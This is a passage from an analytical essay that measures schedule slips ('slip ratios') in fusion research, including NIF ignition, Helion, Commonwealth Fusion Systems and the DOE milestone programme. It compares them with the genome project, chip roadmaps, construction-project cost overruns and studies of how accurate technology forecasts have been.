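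Callahan (2024) describes how the designers then made progress by identifying what limited a design, building a new one to get around it, and improving that until they hit the next limit. They replaced the plastic shell with diamond, which allowed a shorter laser pulse and a faster implosion. They also enlarged the capsules and changed the hohlraum so that more of the laser's energy reached the capsules. *Experiments conducted in the burning plasma regime with inertial fusion implosions* (2021) mentions that flaws in the larger capsules held back some early attempts.

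In 2016 the NNSA would not commit to ignition and set a goal of deciding by 2020 whether NIF could achieve it, according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits*. A 2019 conference tutorial, *Progress towards achieving ignition on the National Ignition Facility*, estimated that the product of pressure and confinement time had to rise by another 30 percent.

On August 8, 2021, a shot released more than 1.3 MJ, which was eight times the yield of that spring's experiments and 25 times the 2018 record, according to R&D World. It passed Hurricane's tipping point but failed the campaign's test of ignition, because it released less energy than the roughly 1.9 MJ the laser had delivered. The designers then used slightly more laser energy, and on December 5, 2022, a shot released 3.15 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser energy. The table includes later results from *Igniting the future*, an overview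 by the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM.

| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record reported in September 2011 | up to 1.6 | 0.0017 | about 0.001 |
| August 2021 | about 1.9 | 1.3 | about 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.54 |
| October 8, 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

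The last two shots used the same target design and almost the same laser energy, but the second released 70 percent more energy than the first. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and better control of the laser. The April 2025 result was still the record in March 2026, when *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) described an upgrade meant to raise yields to 30 MJ or more.

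None of these shots released as much energy as the facility used to fire the laser. NIF stores 300 to 400 MJ of electricity in its capacitors for a shot, and even the record shot released only 2 to 3 percent of that.

### The slip ratio

The clock for the table starts in June 2005, except for the building of the laser, which began in March 1997.

| Milestone | Planned | Reached | Slip ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
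| Laser complete | About 2002 | March 2009 | about 2.4 |
| First ignition experiments | July to September 2010 | September 2010 | 1.0 |
| Laser at 1.8 MJ | By March 2011 | Between autumn 2011 and May 2012 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Ignition, original end date | September 2011 | December 2022 | 2.8 |
| Ignition, revised end date | September 2012 | December 2022 | 2.4 |

The ratio of 2.8 is the fairest score for ignition because it uses the first end date. Hurricane's definition would lower it to 2.6. Physics Today counts from the first ignition experiments in 2010 and calls the campaign a two-year effort, which gives a ratio of 6.1.

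Building the laser also took more than twice as long as planned and went more than $2 billion over budget, so the engineering was late as well as the physics. By 2005, though, most of the engineering uncertainty was gone. The campaign's managers forecast the remaining equipment fairly well, but they were much worse at forecasting how the fuel would behave.

### Did the simulations cause the delay?

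Congress, as well as the simulations, influenced the date. It wanted ignition by 2010, and *NIF responds to fusion 'deadline' expiry* (2012) calls the September 2012 deadline arbitrary. The physicists also lost about half of the three years after the laser's completion to installing and testing equipment. But another year and a half would not have been enough to close the gap, which took ten years.

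The simulations made an early deadline look reasonable. They predicted ignition with energy to spare, so the managers planned for a short series of adjustments to a design they expected to work. Instead, the physicists had to find out why it didn't work and develop several new designs. A schedule based on JASON's doubts would have left time for that, although nobody knew how much it would take.

The modellers were closer to the truth about the size of the laser. In October 2023 a target ignited with 1.9 MJ, only slightly more than NIF's original specification. But they underestimated how good the target had to be, an error that better simulations later helped to correct. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) credits detailed three-dimensional models, along with better instruments, smoother capsules and more laser energy.

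### Why the work continued

When the deadline passed, the physicists still had a working laser and instruments good enough to diagnose what had gone wrong. They could change one part of a target and fire again, whereas tokamak researchers eventually have to build another machine. Their sponsor, the NNSA, also had other uses for the laser. Donald Cook, who ran its defence programmes, said in October 2012 that the ultimate purpose had never been ignition but maintaining the nuclear weapons stockpile without test explosions.

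This claim was convenient a week after the missed deadline, but the NNSA's spending supports it. Ignition had taken up about 80 percent of NIF's time, and the agency planned to cut ignition's share of shots to 40 percent in 2013 and give 50 percent to weapons research. It still requested $84 million for ignition that year, compared with $109 million the year before. Weapons scientists already had a backlog of other experiments, so NIF could justify its running costs even if no target ever ignited. MFTF-B, the magnetic mirror that the Department of Energy closed as soon as it was completed, had no second use.

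Some members of Congress objected to spending so much on ignition after the campaign had ended. A review panel led by Alvin Trivelpiece, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, urged the government to continue and called deadlines for experimental discoveries "often unrealistic", according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone*. The panel turned out to be right about NIF, but its argument would have been just as persuasive if ignition had been impossible. As late as 2016, the NNSA could not tell whether NIF could achieve ignition.

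## Private fusion companies and payment by milestone

Unlike the National Ignition Facility, private fusion companies have no weapons programme to support them, so most must persuade investors that a power station will come soon enough to repay their investment. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) counts more than 50 such companies, twice as many as five years earlier. They raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Most promise electricity in the 2030s, so it is too early to judge their predictions, but a few gave earlier dates.

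### Promises that have come due

In October 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin announced plans for a fusion reactor small enough to fit on a truck. It expected to have a prototype in five years and reactors ready for use in ten. It built some small experiments and gave up the project around 2021.

TAE Technologies, a Californian company, wants to fuse hydrogen with boron, a reaction that releases very few neutrons but needs far higher temperatures than fusing deuterium with tritium. In January 2019 its chief executive, Michl Binderbauer, expected to commercialise the technology within five years. In 2022 TAE planned to use a machine called Copernicus to show by 2025 that net energy was achievable. It achieved neither goal and now aims to have its first power plant in the early 2030s.

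The table adds Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, two of the best-funded American fusion companies. A promise dated only by year counts as due at the end of that year. For unfinished work, the ratio is a lower bound as of December 2026.

| Company | Promise | Made | Due | Result | Slip ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockheed Martin | Prototype reactor | 2014 | 2019 | Abandoned | above 2.4 |
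| Lockheed Martin | Reactors ready for use | 2014 | 2024 | Abandoned | above 1.2 |
| TAE | Commercial technology | 2019 | 2024 | Not reached | above 1.6 |
| Helion | Net electricity from a prototype | 2021 | 2024 | Not shown, goal reworded | above 1.6 |
| Helion | Electricity for Microsoft | 2023 | 2028 | Not yet due, goal reworded | – |
| Commonwealth | Large superconducting magnet | 2018 | 2021 | September 2021 | about 1.2 |
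| Commonwealth | Net energy from SPARC | 2021 | 2025 | Not yet attempted | above 1.2 |
| Commonwealth | SPARC starts operating | 2024 | 2026 | Expected in 2027 | about 1.2 |

The only promise in the table that a company has kept, more or less on time, was for a component. The sample leans towards companies with bold target dates, though. Neuhauser (2026) points out in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that virtually every other developer has aimed for the 2030s at the earliest. The more cautious companies may do better.

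### Helion rewords its goals

Helion, based in Everett, Washington, fires two plasmas into each other and squeezes the merged plasma with a magnetic field. As the plasma expands again, it pushes back on the field and drives a current in the surrounding coils, so the design needs no steam turbine. The coils also recover much of the electricity used to squeeze the plasma, so generating electricity is a significant achievement only if the machine returns more than it used.

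In 2021 Helion expected Polaris, its seventh prototype, to produce net electricity as soon as 2024. It has since changed the goal from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which only requires converting some of the fusion energy into electricity. Helion says the industry had never defined net electricity well and the term confused people. This explanation has some merit, because a company could claim net electricity without counting the power used for pumps and cooling. But Helion could have published a definition and kept the goal.

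Helion reports on its *News & media* page that Polaris was the first privately funded machine to run on deuterium and tritium, and that its plasma reached 150 million degrees. Temperature is only one of the three factors in the triple product. According to GeekWire's *Helion gives behind-the-scenes tour of secretive 60-foot fusion prototype*, Helion intends to fuel its generators with deuterium and helium-3. That reaction needs even hotter fuel.

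Helion's first power plant, Orion, is under construction at Malaga in eastern Washington. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy at least 50 megawatts from the company beginning in 2028. Neuhauser reports that during 2026 Helion removed from its website a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. The site now says that the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, but doesn't define the phrase. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference in the summer that Orion would certainly not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. That will take until at least 2029 or 2030.

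The date for full power has changed less than it seems, because Helion's earlier wording already allowed for a ramp-up after the start. A plant that began supplying power in 2028 could have reached 50 megawatts in 2029 without breaking the promise. The date for first supplying power has changed more. According to Siebens, the Microsoft contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether that includes supplying any electricity. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* gives 2029 as the company's date for delivering electricity to the grid.

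Helion is also still experimenting. GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* describes a small machine that the company planned to have running by the end of summer 2026, which would leave about two years to apply what it learns to Orion's final design.

Two physicists published papers in 2026 that question whether Helion's method can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem wrong by orders of magnitude. Karl Lackner examined Helion's assumption that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, which matters because hot electrons radiate energy away. He concluded that the temperature difference probably would not last in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover electricity much more efficiently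 than older estimates suggest, and can finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. Nicolas admits he is pessimistic about every fusion company, but Helion publishes much less than its competitors, so outsiders can do little to check its reply.

### SPARC's magnets and its plasma

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Devens, Massachusetts. SPARC can be much smaller than ITER because its magnets use a newer superconductor that tolerates stronger fields. If the plasma's pressure stays in the same proportion to the magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field. ITER's field is 5.3 tesla and SPARC's maximum is 12.2, so the gain is:

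(12.2 / 5.3)⁴ ≈ 28

In Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *What's new at CFS*, chief executive Bob Mumgaard describes the company's founding plan as a sequence: magnets, a factory for more magnets, SPARC, and then power plants called ARC. The plan began with the only part of the early design that worried the outside physicists who reviewed it, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article on the company's blog. In 2018 Commonwealth gave itself about three years to develop the magnets, and its first large one worked in September 2021. A second type, for pulsed fields, passed its test in 2024. By August 2026 the company had tested 13 of the 18 main magnets for SPARC, with nearly identical results.

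The company has not yet attempted any of SPARC's plasma milestones. In 2021 it expected net energy by 2025. The encyclopedia article *Commonwealth Fusion Systems* says that by October 2024 the company was aiming to start the machine in 2026 and pass a Q of 1 in 2027. In April 2026 Mumgaard told Reuters, in an interview carried by Air Freight News, that SPARC was more than 75 percent complete and would turn on in 2027, and that a 2026 start was less likely. Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion* reports that SPARC was about 80 percent built at the end of July and that construction was due to finish in early to mid 2027.

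Judging by those percentages, the new date seems tight. SPARC gained at most about five percentage points in 100 days. At that pace, the last 20 would take another 400 days, until September 2027. This is only weak evidence, because the figures are rough and construction rarely moves at a steady pace.

The company has better grounds for confidence that SPARC will pass a Q of 1 than that it will do so on schedule. SPARC is designed for a Q above 10, so even if it missed that target by a factor of four, as TFTR missed breakeven, it would still reach 2.5. Operators could also pass 1 in two ways, either with an ordinary plasma at the maximum magnetic field, or with a weaker field and the better-insulated kind of plasma that German physicists discovered in 1982.

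Commonwealth is investing in its next machine before it has that result. It is putting all of the $1 billion it raised in July into ARC, a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia that it wants to operate in the early 2030s, according to Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026). Google has agreed to buy half of the output. Commonwealth is overlapping its machines as the American planners of 1976 did, and it runs the same risk, since a surprise in SPARC could force a redesign of ARC.

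### Paying companies after the test

In 2022 the U.S. Department of Energy set up a programme that pays fusion companies for results. *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian, 2026), written by three former officials who worked on the programme, explains how it runs. Hsu and Wurzel, whose records of fusion performance supplied the Q values given earlier, now have financial interests in some of the companies they discuss, but they are frank about what went wrong.

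A company proposes a series of milestones, with an estimated cost and a requested payment for each. Officials then press it to add a measurable test to each milestone. "Build and test a magnet" is not enough, because it doesn't state how well the magnet must perform. Officials repeatedly ask companies what performance would be convincing evidence that a serious technical risk is gone. Some milestones concern business instead, such as applying for a licence or showing bank statements to prove that the company can pay for the work.

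The company does the work at its own expense and submits a report. Outside experts review the technical milestones, sometimes at the company's site. If the department agrees that the company has met the milestone, it pays a sum fixed in advance, which must be less than half the milestone's cost. The company therefore bears the cost of overruns and failed attempts.

In the first 18 months, each company had to deliver an early design of a pilot plant and a technology roadmap. After five years, each should have either a preliminary engineering design or a large improvement in the performance of its device. The department chose eight companies, more than the three to five it had expected, because officials wanted several chances of success and as much private investment as possible. The figures below are in millions of dollars, as of September 10, 2026.

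| Company | Approach | Obligated | Paid | Private equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonwealth | Tokamak | 33.1 | 9.7 | 3,908 |
| Zap Energy | Z pinch | 17.8 | 4.0 | 324 |
| Thea Energy | Stellarator | 13.7 | 3.0 | 130 |
| Xcimer Energy | Laser | 13.5 | 8.5 | 165 |
| Realta Fusion | Magnetic mirror | 12.5 | 3.1 | 45 |
| Type One Energy | Stellarator | 9.5 | 3.0 | 175 |
| Tokamak Energy | Tokamak | 7.5 | 3.0 | 274 |
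| Focused Energy | Laser | 7.5 | 2.2 | 267 |
| Total | | 115.1 | 36.5 | 5,288 |

A stellarator confines plasma in a ring with twisted magnetic fields, and a Z pinch squeezes plasma by running a current through it. The government has committed, or "obligated", money equal to 2.2 percent of what private investors have put in, and its payments so far equal 0.7 percent of private investment. Congress authorised $415 million for 2021 to 2027 but had provided $200 million by fiscal 2026.

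### The programme's own delays

The department announced its choices on May 31, 2023, but the companies did not all sign their agreements until June 2024. The two sides settled most of the milestones within a month or two. The contract terms took longer because the department's lawyers and contracting officers started from standard terms, written for projects in which the government pays most of the costs. The companies were paying most of the costs themselves and refused to give the government the usual rights to their inventions. After six months of stalemate, the Energy Secretary's office had to step in.

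Even under the compromise, many companies narrowed or removed technical milestones so that the government would have no claim on the inventions involved. As a result, the programme checks less of their work than its designers intended. Many companies had also finished or nearly finished their early milestones by the time the agreements took effect, so the payments for those milestones can hardly have sped up the work.

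The first period should have ended around December 2025. In September 2026, nearly 28 months after signing, some companies were still completing its final milestones and many were negotiating those for the second period. The first period therefore has a slip ratio of at least 1.5. Reviews and payments often took months, and officials struggled to find experts with no ties to the companies. Some reviewers asked open-ended questions that went beyond the agreed test. Several companies also needed help from national laboratories, and each agreement with a laboratory could take more than a year.

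None of these delays came from plasma physics, and the companies could keep working on private money in the meantime. The companies seem to value the reviews more than the payments. Some firms outside the programme asked to join without payment so that their milestones would be checked, but the department could not get approval for this.

The checks are less useful to the public because companies can keep the details of their milestones secret for up to 30 years, so outsiders often cannot tell how hard a test was. In *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*, Commonwealth Fusion Systems presents the department's approvals as evidence of how far along ARC is. Approval of an early design shows that experts found the work complete and credible, but it falls far short of showing that the plant will run.

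### What NASA had that the department did not

The fusion industry's lobbyists took the idea from NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme. It began in 2006 and paid companies by milestone to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. Alan Lindenmoyer, who managed the NASA programme, now advises the fusion programme. NASA selected SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, dropped Kistler a year later for failing to raise enough private money, and replaced it with Orbital Sciences. SpaceX and Orbital both eventually delivered cargo, and Hsu and colleagues credit the programme with large savings and with starting the commercial space industry.

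SpaceX, however, planned its last demonstration flight for September 2009 and completed it in May 2012, a slip ratio of 1.9. Payment by milestone protected NASA from paying for a failure but did not make the original schedule realistic.

NASA also had several advantages. It had $500 million available from the start, as Lindenmoyer often reminds the fusion officials, and it paid nearly half of the development costs, so companies had good reason to accept its terms. It needed the cargo flights and was ready to buy them, whereas the Department of Energy is not promising to buy fusion electricity. Most importantly, SpaceX had to do more cheaply what engineers had been doing for half a century, putting spacecraft into orbit, while fusion companies have no working power plant to copy yet.

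### Why early dates attract money

Startups find it hard to raise money without a clear route to revenue, so they have a reason to publish early dates. Helion's were the earliest in the industry, and investors valued it at $15.5 billion in June 2026. Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*, reports that the company added another $35 million a week after the news that it had hedged its wording. Those investors may have committed earlier, but the hedging did not end the round.

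This can bias the published dates even if every founder is honest. If founders disagree about how long fusion will take, the most optimistic can offer the quickest return and will probably find it easiest to raise money. Missing a date may also do them little harm if they have already raised the money. Helion defends its schedule as a risk worth taking, and an ambitious target may well make engineers work faster. But an investor who backs several risky companies can accept a low chance of success in each, while a utility planning its power supply needs a date that the company will probably meet.

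Investors can also reward results. Commonwealth's successful magnet test in 2021 led to a $1.8 billion funding round, still the largest in the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). The company's latest round included pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which can wait longer than venture capitalists for a return. Hsu and colleagues note that Thea raised $100 million after the department approved its early plant design, but do not claim that the approval caused the investment.

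### Critics and the results that could change their minds

Wallace Manheimer, a retired physicist from the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, predicts in *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development* (2022) that every fusion start-up will fail and that no commercial fusion plant will operate this century. He wants to use fusion neutrons to make fuel for ordinary nuclear reactors instead, which would require much less from the fusion device. He also denies that there is a climate crisis, despite overwhelming evidence, which is a reason to check his confident claims. In *Fusion* (2024), he observes that most of the published sceptics are retired and have no sponsors to please. That removes one source of bias, but he has promoted his own alternative for decades.

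Manheimer did not consider laser fusion a serious contender until the National Ignition Facility's success. He now wants the government to move money from magnetic fusion to laser fusion.

Other experts object mainly to the commercial dates. Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times he was confident a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. But he expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around mid-century. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time.

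For SPARC, a Q of 1 would be a historic result but a fairly weak test of ARC. Helium carries a fifth of the fusion energy, so its share of the plasma's total heating is:

helium's share = (Q / 5) / (1 + Q / 5) = Q / (Q + 5)

At a Q of 1, fusion reactions supply 17 percent of the plasma's heating, and external heaters supply the rest. The fusion share reaches half at a Q of 5 and 67 percent at 10. ARC will need a burning plasma, and SPARC would show how one behaves only in the upper part of this range. A presentation by Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2025) lists that behaviour among the questions to which physicists already expect an answer. It lists the removal of waste heat as exploratory, because existing solutions do not scale well to ARC or the data are missing. SPARC could therefore reach its energy target and still reveal a serious problem for the ARC power plant.

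The test for Helion would be a full account of the electricity entering and leaving Polaris during one shot, with enough data for outsiders to check it. The National Academies have already proposed a standard for a pilot plant, which Hsu and colleagues cite: more than 50 megawatts of net electricity for over three continuous hours, a timely path to a full year of power, and a price that private investors would pay.

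## Features that separated the schedules that held from those that slipped

Private fusion companies are mostly late, even though they have competitors, impatient investors and managers who must meet the dates they publish. Chipmakers faced the same pressures in the 1990s and were early. Scoring every case on the same list of features helps show what else separates the two.

People have credited each of the eight features below with the success of the genome project or the chip roadmaps, or blamed its absence for fusion's failures.

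| Feature | Test |
| --- | --- |
| A working method at the start | Had anyone already got the result, however slowly, expensively or on however small a scale? |
| One agreed unit | Could an outsider plot progress towards the goal on a single axis? |
| Many similar pieces | Does the job consist mostly of repeating one small unit that works by itself? |
| Short cycles | Could the team see the effect of a change within months? |
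| Substitutes | Did another route lead to the same milestone if the favoured one failed? |
| Money | Did roughly the amount the planners assumed arrive? |
| Planners who did the work | Did the people who set the date also have to meet it? |
| Rivals | Was anyone else trying to get there first? |

### The cases side by side

Two of the eight cases have two rows each because they contain a pair of milestones with very different results. The conditions column shows whether the plan's stated conditions, such as a minimum budget, were met, and a dash means the date had none. ITER's ratio assumes it meets its current date of 2034.

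| Case | Slip ratio | Conditions met | Method | Unit | Pieces | Cycles | Substitutes | Money | Planners | Rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Genome Project | 0.83 | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | part |
| Price of a genome | 1.0 to 1.4 | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | yes |
| Medical forecasts | 1.7 to 1.9, or missed | – | no | no | no | no | no | part | no | yes |
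| Chip feature sizes | 0.75 to 1.0 | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| EUV lithography | 2.7 | – | part | yes | no | part | no | yes | part | part |
| 450 mm wafers | above 3 | – | part | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 1976 fusion plan | above 2.3 | no | no | part | no | no | part | no | part | part |
| ITER | 2.6 | – | part | no | part | no | no | yes | part | no |
| National Ignition Facility | 2.8 | – | no | yes | part | part | part | yes | yes | no |
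| Private fusion companies | 1.2 to above 2.4 | – | no | part | part | part | part | yes | yes | yes |

Some of these scores are debatable. Chip feature sizes get a yes for method because, as Spencer and Seidel mention, engineers in the mid-1990s already had experimental transistors with gates of about 0.07 micrometres, the feature size planned for 2010. They couldn't mass-produce them, but they knew that transistors that small would work. EUV gets a no for substitutes because its engineers had no alternative if the light source stayed too weak, although their customers could fall back on older lithography machines.

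Four features (a working method, similar pieces, short cycles and substitutes) get a clear yes in all three rows where the schedule roughly held, and in none of the others. The result is fragile, because if every "part" counted as a yes, each feature would also be present in three of the other rows. Even then, no late programme would have all four.

All three successes also had an agreed unit for measuring progress, but so did EUV and the National Ignition Facility (NIF), which both slipped. EUV engineers could count watts, and NIF physicists measured the energy from every shot. A good unit helps everyone see that a programme is late, but it does not speed up the work.

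The other three features are weaker predictors of whether a schedule held. The genome project received less money than its planners had assumed and finished early, while ITER and NIF received more than their first budgets and slipped badly. NIF slipped even though its planners worked at the laboratory that had to meet the deadline. Fusion companies have more than 50 rivals, and competition probably speeds up research, as Celera's did for the draft genome. But it also tempts companies to promise earlier dates, and the slip ratio gets worse if promised timelines shrink more than the actual ones.

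### Contrasts inside one programme

Programmes differ in country, decade, budget and management as well as in the eight features. Two milestones within the same programme share most of that background, so differences between them are easier to interpret.

The genome institute and its director set dates for both the price of a genome and the medical results, and only the price target was met roughly on time. This shows that a capable institution can be right about one schedule and wrong about another in the same years. But the two goals differed in method, unit, pieces, cycles and substitutes, so the comparison cannot show which feature made the difference.

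The chip roadmap offers a more helpful comparison because fewer things differed between the dates that held and the one that slipped. The same companies, using the same tables, met their dates for feature size and missed the date for EUV by ten years. According to Spencer and Seidel, the lithography group in 1994 expected the industry to move eventually from light to some other way of printing, but had no preferred choice. This didn't endanger the feature-size dates, because any method that printed small enough lines would meet them, whereas the EUV date depended on EUV working. The contrast is the best evidence that substitutes help a schedule hold, and it suggests that planners should set dates for results and leave the means open. The comparison is imperfect, because the success of the substitutes was one reason EUV was late.

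Commonwealth Fusion Systems seems to show a similar contrast between its magnets and its power plants. The magnets are similar to one another, and the company could test them one at a time. The first large one scored about 1.2. If SPARC produces net energy by the end of 2027, that promise will score about 1.4, not much worse. The power plant is not due yet, so this contrast is still mostly a prediction.

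From 2005, the same managers at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) forecast their equipment well, with ratios of actual to forecast time of 1.0 to 1.2, and ignition badly, with a ratio of 2.8. Funding, planners and rivals were the same for both. The most obvious difference is that the equipment had a proven working method, since engineers had installed lasers and instruments before, but nobody had ignited a target. A proven method still doesn't guarantee that work will finish on time. NIF's laser was late even though it consists of 192 similar beams.

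### Money and difficulty in fusion

For fusion, the table can't separate the effect of a lack of money from that of difficult physics. The 1976 plan had neither its requested funding nor a proven method, and either lack could have stopped it. Separating the two effects would require comparing a programme that had a proven method but very little money with one that had plenty of money but no proven method.

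Money alone does not keep a project on schedule. NIF had its funding and still took 2.8 times as long as planned. Lack of money, however, can stop a plan that engineers could probably have carried out. The closest example is the 450-millimetre wafer, which extended something the industry had done several times, but nobody would pay for it and it never arrived. The genome project doesn't contradict this, because its funding shortfall was much smaller than fusion's.

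The same confusion could arise again. The U.S. National Academies recommended a pilot plant that would produce net electricity between 2035 and 2040. Hsu and colleagues recount that the White House then aimed for the early 2030s. Congress raised the milestone programme's yearly budget from $25 million in 2022 to $70 million in 2026, but has still provided far less than the total it authorised. If the pilot plants are late, their supporters could again blame the government's budget. That argument will be weaker this time because private investors are paying for most of the work.

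### What large construction projects add

Ten rows are too few to test a pattern, but much larger datasets cover projects with some of the same features. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared the final cost of 11,011 projects, of 23 types and from 126 countries, with the estimate at the final decision to build. A ratio of 1 between the two means that a project cost what its owners expected, after adjusting for inflation.

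| Type of project | Projects | Average cost ratio | Share more than 50 percent over budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |
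| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% |

Their explanation is modularity. A solar farm repeats one small unit, the solar cell, in panels, arrays and fields of arrays. Builders design most dams and nuclear plants for one site. Modularity is close to the test for similar pieces, and the two ends of the table fit it well.

Modularity explains the middle of the ranking less well. Roads and pipelines overrun by only about 15 percent on average, though neither is built from identical factory-made units. Familiarity could also explain the pattern, since contractors build roads all the time and Olympic parks rarely. Solar farms are both modular and familiar, so they can't show which explanation is right. Flyvbjerg and colleagues would have liked to measure how modular each project type is and compare that with its overruns, but they sorted the types into two groups instead. The solar figure also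 comes from only 41 projects, one of which overran by more than 50 percent.

Dividing a project into pieces may not prevent overruns if the pieces depend on one another. Software is easy to divide into modules, but its average overrun is nearly as bad as that of dams. Fewer than one IT project in five goes far over budget, so a small number of very large overruns must account for much of the average. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) suggests that the risk rises when many components depend on one another. ITER's vessel has the same weakness because its nine similar sectors are useless until they fit together, whereas a finished stretch of DNA was useful the day a laboratory published it.

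These figures are for cost. There is less evidence on time, but it points the same way. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a dam, reports an average schedule overrun of 42 percent for hydroelectric dams and a median of 27 percent. Wind and solar projects did significantly better, and only nuclear power did significantly worse. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) reports that a fifth of nuclear projects took more than twice as long as planned.

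By that standard, EUV, ITER and NIF, with ratios of 2.6 to 2.8, would all rank among the worst fifth of nuclear construction projects. The comparison is a little unfair because construction statistics start at the decision to build, when most of the research is over, while these ratios start when someone first published a date. For the same reason, the overrun studies are of some use for judging ITER's construction but almost none for judging whether its plasma will perform.

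### How often technology forecasts come true

Studies of forecasts look at predictions made before anyone has decided to build anything. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine attributes of past forecasts, such as the forecasting method and time horizon, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for an event in 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, which corresponds to a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3.

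In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found that about 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those that looked further ahead. Three of the ten rows in the comparison above pass the same test if the genome price is judged by its first target. That share is within the range for ordinary forecasts, but only by coincidence, because the ten were not chosen at random.

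Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a significant difference to forecast accuracy in the study by Fye and colleagues. Forecasters who extrapolated from numbers were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. The history of EUV fits this pattern, since most experts were right that it would work but wrong by many years about the date.

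A follow-up study did not reproduce the effect of the time horizon. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts published between the 1960s and 2000 that looked at least ten years ahead. They covered population and the economy as well as technology. About 35 percent succeeded, and it made no difference whether they looked ten years ahead or more than twenty. Forecasts extrapolated from numbers succeeded 48 percent of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16 percent. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so the low rate may reflect that study rather than experts in general.

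Both studies also found that events were as likely to come early as late, which seems hard to reconcile with fusion and EUV, where almost every miss was late. Part of the explanation must be that a delay can be measured only once the event has happened. Mullins calculated the error in years only for events with a known date, so a reactor that was never built would count as a failure but not as a delay. Unlike detached forecasters, people who write research plans also want funding, which gives them a motive to choose early dates.

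Kott and Perconti were much more positive about long-range forecasts. They took 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, including some from a novel, and asked ten senior army scientists how far each had come true. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. That score isn't comparable with the 14 percent figure, because the scientists gave full marks to a technology that arrived at any time before 2020, anywhere in the world, and could also give partial credit.

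Their comparison between fields is more useful because the same judges applied the same rules. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) had found a similar gap. Fewer than half of 100 forecasts made in 1967 about the rest of the century were good and timely, but about 80 percent of those about computers and communication were. Albright attributed the difference to trends that forecasters could extend, since these technologies were already improving steadily and getting cheaper in 1967.

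That amounts to having a working method and a unit. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reaches a similar conclusion from the poor record of the breakthroughs picked by MIT's *Technology Review*. It attributes that record to a likely preference for new science and recommends watching technologies that are already improving fast.

### How well past costs predict future ones

If trends make forecasts accurate, it matters how far ahead a trend can be trusted. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected between 10 and 39 years of cost data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted six formulas to the data up to a given year, used each to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, or the experience curve, in which costs fall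 with cumulative production. Moore's law, in the general form that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, was close behind.

Moore's law and Wright's law did about equally well because they give the same forecast when production grows by a steady percentage a year, as it usually did. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

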